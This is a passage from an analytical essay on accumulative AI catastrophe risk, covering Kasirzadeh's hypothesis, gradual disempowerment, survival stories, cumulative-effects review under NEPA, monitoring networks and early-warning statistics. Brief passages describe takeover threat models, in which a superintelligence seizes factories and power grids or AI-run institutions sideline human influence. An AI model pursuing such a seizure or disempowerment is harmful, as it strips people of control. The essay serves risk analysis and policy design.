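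These shares describe causation, not guilt. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People make choices both when they invent something and when they adopt it, and in this example officials also chose not to refill the warehouse. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly argue that fossil fuel companies remain culpable for climate change, even though the system rewards extraction and billions of people want the energy.

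### Whether a catastrophe has to be a single event

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the final event in an existential catastrophe can be modest, whereas Toby Ord, whom she quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Both views fit the second country without contradicting each other on the facts. Ord could call the storm the decisive event because the country was still working the day before, while Kasirzadeh could point to the five years in which the warehouse emptied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies sudden systemic failures as "decisive" because an identifiable incident triggers them, but accepts that the vulnerability builds up beforehand. By that standard, the blackout in Kasirzadeh's own MISTER scenario is decisive. Li and colleagues also treat events and long-run patterns as different but compatible ways of examining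 risk.

Ord also recognizes slow causes. In another passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he contrasts nuclear weapons, which pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, a gradual process that results from everyone's small choices. So his insistence on a single event seems to be a decision about what to call the catastrophe, not a prediction of how it would happen.

The accumulative hypothesis does conflict with the decisive hypothesis about AI, which is more specific than Ord's definition. As Kasirzadeh states it, the decisive hypothesis requires a superintelligence, so if nobody ever builds one, that risk disappears but the accumulative risk remains. The two also differ on how much earlier damage matters. A superintelligence that could seize the factories and power grids of a healthy world would hardly need that world to be weakened first. Under the accumulative hypothesis,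 the same trigger should cause collapse much more often in a weakened society than in a healthy one, and researchers could at least test this in simulations.

Which event a government blames can still affect its policy. A government that blames the storm may pay for better forecasts of solar activity, while one that blames the warehouse will buy transformers. Kasirzadeh wants both kinds of protection for AI: central control of the most advanced systems, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch separate sectors and share what they find.

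The outcome may also become certain well before the trigger. If large solar storms are certain to return and the second country can no longer afford any spares, its failure to recover became certain on the day it lost that ability, and perhaps nobody noticed anything unusual at the time.

### Past collapses and a connected world

Past collapses are the main historical evidence that a collapse need not be permanent. The palace kingdoms of Greece fell around 1200 BC, and the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. When the Western Roman Empire broke up, the city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, and it did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Both collapses were regional, and the Eastern Roman Empire lasted for another thousand years. Later societies more than made up for the losses.

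Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, which is a good reason to expect a collapse to reach further. A wider collapse can also make recovery harder by removing outside help. The Greeks regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. If every literate society had collapsed at the same time, the Greeks would have had nobody to learn from.

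However, losing outside help slows recovery without making it impossible. People have invented writing independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Connection also makes knowledge harder to lose. Only a few palace scribes knew the script that the Greeks forgot, whereas thousands of libraries around the world own textbooks on electrical engineering. Kasirzadeh's reply therefore supports the claim that a collapse would reach further, but not that it would be permanent. History does not rule out a permanent collapse either, since no industrial civilization has collapsed worldwide.

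### Lost techniques and dormant risks

Manheim suggests that a loss could last because people who adopt a new system discard the old equipment, and the workers who knew how to use it eventually leave. An old computer program may run only on an emulator, software that imitates the old machine but depends on a new one. Nobody can easily build the old machine again, because its maker scrapped the production line long ago. Flaws can also stay hidden for years, so by the time a failure reveals one, a system may be four or five steps past the last safe version.

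American farms show both the strength and the limits of this argument. They had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960. If tractors had stopped working in 1960, farmers could not have gone back to horses the next spring, and many people might have starved. But if the herd had then grown by 10 per cent a year, it would have returned to 25 million in about 22 years.

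People can rediscover a technique too. By 2000 the United States had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. The government had demolished the plant, and few of its staff remained. Engineers managed to make Fogbank again by 2008, after spending tens of millions of dollars. But they had the support of a rich, functioning state, which survivors of a collapse would lack.

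Manheim accepts that collapse requires several uncertain conditions, including that people cannot replace complex systems with simpler ones. This condition is easy to believe over weeks, since a city without running water cannot dig enough wells in time, but much harder to believe over centuries. His argument therefore explains better why a collapse might be deep and deadly than why it might be permanent.

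Arnscheidt and colleagues describe another obstacle to recovery, which they call latent risk, meaning risk that is dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a catastrophe then stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly, and the survivors would have to cope with both the catastrophe and the warming.

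Latent risk could trap people in a collapsed state. The industrial revolution may have depended on a feedback loop in which each new source of energy helped people obtain more. Survivors might be unable to repeat this, because earlier generations have used most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. But metals would be easier to get than they were for the first industrial societies, since people could take them from ruined cities. Survivors could also get some energy from charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make part of its iron, and from small dams.

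Survivors could also die out on a planet that was still habitable. Without industrial farming, the population would fall sharply and might split into isolated groups. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such groups could become too small to cooperate effectively well before they became too small to be genetically viable. But they acknowledge that all reasoning about the world after a collapse is speculative.

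Dependence on a useful invention can create latent risk too. Suppose most farmers switch to a high-yield wheat that needs a new protective spray every year, and only three factories can make it. In normal times the wheat is a clear benefit. But if a war closes the factories and stops food imports, the harvest fails when it is most needed. A burst of invention might create dozens of such dependencies within a few years. Governments could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by storing seed from older varieties, as many already do.

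### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a permanent loss that can happen without a trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies sell people what they want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work.

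If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, society would no longer depend on human labor. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies would need their citizens less, just as some states funded by oil revenue can ignore theirs. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. People might still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to write and interpret laws.

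The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Remedies in one area may weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then rely on the state for their income. As the state comes to depend less on its citizens, they lose the leverage they had through strikes, taxes and revolts. This is the paper's best reason for calling the loss of influence effectively irreversible. People have regained lost freedoms before, as in South Korea and Taiwan, but those governments needed educated workers.

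Even so, "effectively irreversible" is a prediction about politics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a higher standard, which requires every realistic means of restoring human influence to be gone for good, not just heavy dependence on AI. Jedlička again expects organized resistance, and thinks the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why resistance might fail, for instance because companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, but does not establish that it would.

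*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines gradual disempowerment with the accumulative hypothesis, although the pathway it models has no triggering event. The two dangers need different remedies. Spare transformers and emergency savings protect a society against a shock, but they do not give anyone more influence over a government that no longer needs its citizens. In the formula for permanent loss, gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

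### Survival stories and slow damage

Philosophers have also debated whether accumulated risk changes the odds of surviving AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI would destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. They describe four "survival stories". AI might hit a technical limit before it became dangerous, or people might ban further development. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

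In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a technical limit on AI would not make people safe. Even fairly weak AI could gradually make banks, armies and governments fragile if they all relied on it and on one another. A triggering event could then cause them to collapse.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers this case because it allows for very long periods. If weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to be dangerous, so by their definition AI never reached the safe technical limit. This keeps the model consistent, but it means that people could not tell they were safe just by observing that AI had stopped improving, because the damage might still be building up.

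Vredenburgh's second argument concerns Cappelen and colleagues' view that a serious AI accident could persuade governments to impose a ban. She doubts this would work for accumulated risk, because a resilient system absorbs shocks until it is nearly exhausted. Before the 2008 financial crisis, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. By the time a failure was too big to absorb, the whole system was fragile. She therefore recommends testing resilience directly, as central banks now do when they calculate whether a bank would survive an imagined crash.

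Vredenburgh's argument applies well to gray balls, and Cappelen and colleagues do not answer it in their reply to her. The second country's engineers kept the power on after every attack until the warehouse was empty, so voters had little reason to worry. But the argument is weaker where small failures are visible and people learn from them, as in aviation.

She also argues that the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, can fail to prevent accumulated risk. The principle does not specify whether to judge AI systems individually or together. Each new system adds only a little risk and brings real benefits, so governments that judge them individually may permit every one, even though the systems might be too dangerous to allow when judged together.

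Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, and add that a ban in Europe alone would achieve little while the United States and China carried on. But they think an ideal decision-maker could avoid the trap. Each year of development builds AI more deeply into the economy and makes it harder to remove, so a careful government would count those later risks in this year's decision. At some point the total risk would justify a ban, even if nobody could say exactly when. But the same dependence makes a ban more disruptive every year, so a government that waited until it was sure might find that a ban had become too disruptive to impose.

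## Judging technologies one by one when their harms add up

Governments mostly review technologies separately. One agency approves a pesticide, another licenses a drone, and often nobody reviews new software. Each decision can be sensible even when the combined result is bad.

### Twenty approvals that add up to a loss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty technologies each bring a benefit of $3 billion, and that n of them together do $0.25n² billion of harm. A reviewer who considers one technology alone compares $3 billion of benefit with $0.25 billion of harm and approves it. If reviewers approve all twenty this way, the total benefit is $60 billion and the total harm is $100 billion.

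| Technologies in use | Total benefit | Total harm | Net benefit | Harm added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.25 | 8.75 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 5.75 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | −40 | 9.75 |

The best number is six, because the seventh technology adds 3.25 in harm and only 3 in benefit.

The separate reviews fail because they leave out interactions. A harm of 0.25n² equals 0.25 for each of the n technologies plus 0.5 for each pair. Twenty technologies make 190 pairs, which account for 95 of the 100 units of harm, and a review of one technology includes no pairs.

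If the harms only added up, the twenty technologies' total harm would be 5 and their total benefit 60, so the reviewers would be right to approve them all. In general, if harms only add, technologies that each do more good than harm will also do more good than harm together.

The example also assumes that every pair interacts, which is unlikely. If one pair in ten interacted, the total harm would be 14.5, and all twenty technologies would still be worth having. With interactions spread evenly, a society would do better with fewer than twenty only if more than about 29 per cent of pairs interacted.

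Damage that slows repair can have the same effect, even if no two technologies interact directly. Suppose each technology in the damage model adds 1 point of damage a year. With a constant repair rate of one half, each one raises the level at which damage settles by 2 points, however many came before it. If damage slows repair, the first technology raises that level by about 2 points and the twelfth by more than 7. After the thirteenth, damage no longer settles at any level.

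### Why the latest arrival gets the blame

A careful reviewer might count the harm that each new technology would add, given those already in use. This reviewer would approve the first six technologies and refuse the seventh, even though it is no more dangerous than the others. If the technologies had arrived in the reverse order, a different six would be in use.

Counting added harm therefore favors the technologies that came first. A seventh technology with a benefit of 3.2 would fail the test, even though society would gain by replacing one of the first six with it.

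Dividing the harm equally among the technologies does not solve the problem. With all twenty in use, the Shapley value assigns 5 units of harm to each. A regulator who compared this with each one's benefit of 3 would ban them all and lose the net benefit of 9 that six of them could provide. The regulator needs to decide how many technologies to allow before choosing which ones.

An auction of six permits would do both. The United States has used tradable permits to limit sulfur dioxide from power stations since 1995. But a ton of sulfur dioxide is much the same whichever power station emits it, while nobody can say how the harm from a cloned voice compares with the harm from a poisoned well.

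### Cumulative effects in environmental law

Environmental regulators have faced this problem for half a century. A marsh can survive if one landowner fills in an acre, but not if a hundred do. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though agencies need not choose the least harmful option.

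In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told federal agencies to include cumulative impacts in their environmental reviews. It defined a project's cumulative impact as the project's own impact plus those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carried them out. Under this rule, an agency reviewing the seventh technology in the example would have had to count its interactions with the first six.

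*After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) describes a 2014 government study of Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada. The study combined the pipeline's capacity with that of another, Alberta Clipper, to estimate how much the two together would contribute to greenhouse gas emissions.

The national requirement no longer exists. The council dropped its definition in 2020 and restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which the council had based its rules, and the council withdrew all of them that April. It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026), arguing that it had no authority to keep the rules. Agencies now follow their own, and according to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the new procedures do not expressly require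 cumulative analysis.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed the duty, ruling 8–0 in a case about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency need not analyze the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control. The railway's regulator could therefore ignore the effects of oil wells and refineries, even if more drilling was foreseeable.

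Paterson objects that agencies can now split a problem by who regulates each part. This is a serious worry for gray balls, since pesticides, drones and software usually have different regulators. But the ruling allows agencies to look further, and Duquesne Law's *NEPA, Reconsidered* points out that it narrows cumulative analysis without eliminating it. WilmerHale adds that an agency may still lose in court if it leaves out an obviously adjacent project.

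Congress then changed the law itself, and the president signed the new act on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Two days earlier, Waters (2026) wrote in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* that the bill would have agencies consider only effects closely caused by the project itself and exclude those related to separate existing or future projects. If the signed text matches this description, agencies must leave out most of what the council once told them to include.

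An October version of the bill would also have given earlier projects a greater advantage over later ones. In a memo opposing it, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) warns that it would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits. Regulators could then never require early projects to do less damage as others arrived, so later projects would have to make all the adjustments.

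### How well cumulative assessment worked

The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Lance McCold and James Holman examined 89 of the shorter US assessments from 1992 and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. In Canada, Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued in 2006 that project-by-project assessment of cumulative effects was so weak that it might be doing more harm than good. Neither study examined whether better assessments would have prevented damage.

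Court results are even less informative, because an agency can win with a poor assessment. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, reports that agencies won 12 of 13 cases published after the Supreme Court's ruling, which shows how much judges now defer to agencies.

Assessment also causes delays. The Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking ever longer and writing ever longer reports. Supporters of the 2026 act argued that faster decisions would help people build power lines, among other things. A review that delays a replacement power line by two years slows repair, so careful assessment of damage can add to the backlog.

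Part of the difficulty is that a company seeking approval for one project has little information about other companies' projects and no power over them. Under the Clean Water Act, regulators avoid this problem by setting a maximum total load of each pollutant for a polluted river or bay, then dividing it among the sources. This approach doesn't guarantee success. States around Chesapeake Bay missed a 2025 deadline for measures to meet their limits, largely because farm runoff is hard to control.

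### Kasirzadeh's network of monitors

Kasirzadeh proposes tracking accumulated harm from AI through many oversight bodies, each responsible for one sector. These bodies would share data about emerging patterns and try to detect when disruptions are approaching a critical threshold, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks this would help with what she calls the risk fragmentation problem, in which separate groups study social, catastrophic and existential risks, and dangers build up in the gaps between them.

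She considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the cumulative effects of so many small disruptions. She replies that her model's complexity is an advantage, because people who recognize how harms interact can design better-targeted monitoring, whereas simple stories about a single superintelligence leave out how AI affects real institutions. She accepts that the monitoring systems would need a lot of development.

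This reply shows why tracking would be valuable, but not that it is possible, because a realistic model can still have too many unknown quantities to use. Kasirzadeh also sets no thresholds. She suggests basing them on estimates of likelihood and impact, past cases, expert opinion and regular updates, but without a number the monitors would not know when to raise the alarm.

A more modest version of her proposal is easier to defend. Monitors can notice that a society is slow to recover or short of reserves without tracing every cause, just as a doctor can find high blood pressure without knowing what caused it. The AI-specific network would also have to cover harms from other technologies, since people harmed by a new solvent can need the same hospital beds as people harmed by an AI-driven cyberattack.

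Even good monitoring does not ensure that anyone acts. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

### What the monitors would measure

Four kinds of measurement follow from the argument about gray balls, though each can mislead.

| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired backlog | Software flaws or court cases open for more than 90 days | Officials can shrink it by relabeling cases |
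| Recovery time | Days until power returns after a storm of a given strength | No two shocks are quite alike |
| Reserves | Spare transformers, free hospital beds, emergency savings | Several agencies may be counting on the same reserve |
| Correlated failures | The share of hospitals that rely on one software supplier | Firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |

Recovery time can look excellent until just before a collapse, even though it seems the most direct measure of resilience. In the earlier example of the solar storm, engineers in the second country replaced every damaged transformer from the warehouse. A monitor who recorded only how quickly the power came back would have rated the country highly until the last spare was gone. Counting the spares would have revealed the danger years earlier.

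Reserves and shared suppliers are therefore probably the best place to start, because officials can count them before anything goes wrong, and the counts are useful even if nobody knows which technology will cause the next incident. A backlog is more useful for showing that damage is already accumulating faster than it can be repaired. Its age may matter more than its size, since an office with 10,000 new cases may be coping better than one with 1,000 cases, all two years old.

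### Early warnings and false alarms

Researchers have also tested whether statistical signs such as slower recovery (critical slowing down) reliably predict a breakdown. The best evidence comes from a Michigan lake where Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to change the food web, leaving a neighboring lake alone for comparison. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), they report warning signals more than a year before the change was complete.

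The signals are less reliable outside controlled experiments. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable. Among the Pueblo societies, the signal was absent before the final breakdown, and the Zuni area showed a similar signal but did not become violent.

Warning signals can also appear when no tipping point is approaching, as Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Some of their simulated populations collapsed by chance, and the records of those populations often seemed to contain a warning because a run of bad luck can look like slow recovery. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed will therefore find too many signals and overestimate how well the signals work.

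Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when breakdown is rare. Suppose 2 countries in 100 will break down in the next decade, and a test flags 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 1.6 countries that break down and 9.8 that do not, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Such an alarm could justify a closer look or buying a few more spare grid transformers, but it would hardly justify banning a useful technology.

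A burst of invention would leave too little time to collect the data. In the damage model, a small setback fades about four times as fast when the inflow is 4 as when it is 12, but even this large difference is hard to detect from ten yearly figures. The correlation between one year's damage and the next should be about 0.66 in the healthier society, where the inflow is 4, and 0.90 in the more fragile one. With ten figures, the typical random error in estimating the lower correlation is about 0.24, as large as the difference between the two. Cutting that error to a third would take about 90 years of data. Weekly figures would hardly help, because the estimate depends on how many setbacks and recoveries the record contains.

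Officials could avoid some of this difficulty by testing recovery directly. A hospital can switch off its computers for an afternoon and see whether the staff can still treat patients. The drill shows only how well one institution copes with one kind of failure, but officials get the result the same day.

### Restricting technologies or investing in recovery

Liu and colleagues treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, where exposure is the extent to which a hazard can reach whatever is vulnerable to it. Banning one technology removes one hazard, while investing in hospitals, spare parts and emergency savings reduces vulnerability to many.

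Accumulation changes whether banning a technology or building hospitals does more good. A ban is far better if that technology causes nearly all the danger, as a black ball would. But when twenty technologies contribute about equally, banning one leaves most of the danger in place.

The twenty-technology example can show the trade-off. Suppose that investment in recovery could halve all the harm, from 0.25n² to 0.125n²:

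| Policy | Technologies in use | Net benefit, before the cost of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −40 |
| Restriction only | 6 | 9 |
| Investment only | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 12 | 18 |

If the investment costs less than 9, the best policy is to both invest and restrict. Investment also makes restriction less severe, since society can keep twelve technologies instead of six. The extra six might include a better battery or a cancer drug.

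This assumes that one investment helps against every harm, which is too optimistic. Spare hospital beds don't help a family that has lost its savings to fraud. Manheim notes that if failures became easy to anticipate, specific backups could replace more expensive general resilience. But general reserves are safer for unfamiliar inventions.

General investment in resilience also has a weakness that particular restrictions do not, because governments have to make up for companies spending too little on reliability. Manheim argues that, unlike this investment, some of Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world, such as preventive policing or reducing the number of people with destructive motives, would do little about fragility, because ordinary people can cause it by making useful things. Policing still matters for gray balls that are weapons. Manheim recommends more research into technologies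 that promote resilience, and considering how the failure of each new technology would affect the whole system.

Restrictions can do damage if the regulator is wrong about how harms combine. If the harms merely add and the government permits only six technologies, it gets a net benefit of 16.5 instead of 55, a loss of 38.5. If the harms compound and it permits all twenty, it loses 49 compared with the best policy. If the government thought the two cases equally likely, it would do best to permit 11 or 12. It could do better by approving a few at a time and checking whether damage was growing faster than the number of technologies.

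The burden of restrictions also adds up, because each ban needs inspectors, police and court time from the same institutions that deal with incidents. Twenty bans that each seem to need little enforcement could together leave those institutions with less capacity for repair. Liu and colleagues also warn that distrust caused by AI might lead to rushed and counterproductive regulation, but they think a simple technical fix can give politicians a false sense of security and an excuse to avoid harder changes. That danger applies to investment as well as to bans.

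If a government restricts a few moderately harmful technologies, it should look for those that interact with the most others, which may not be those that do the most harm alone. A tool that shuts down hospital computers makes every technology that injures people more dangerous. A ship paint that poisons shellfish might do more harm in an ordinary year, but it would interact with few other harms.

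Accumulation also makes delay a more attractive alternative to a ban. Postponing a black ball for five years achieves nothing if it is just as deadly afterward. But suppose that people need five years to build defenses against each group of six technologies, and that the group no longer interacts with later ones after that. A government could then admit six every five years, and all twenty would be in use by year 15. People would wait up to 15 years for the last technologies, and many could die in the meantime if one of them was a vaccine, so a government would want to admit the most valuable ones first.
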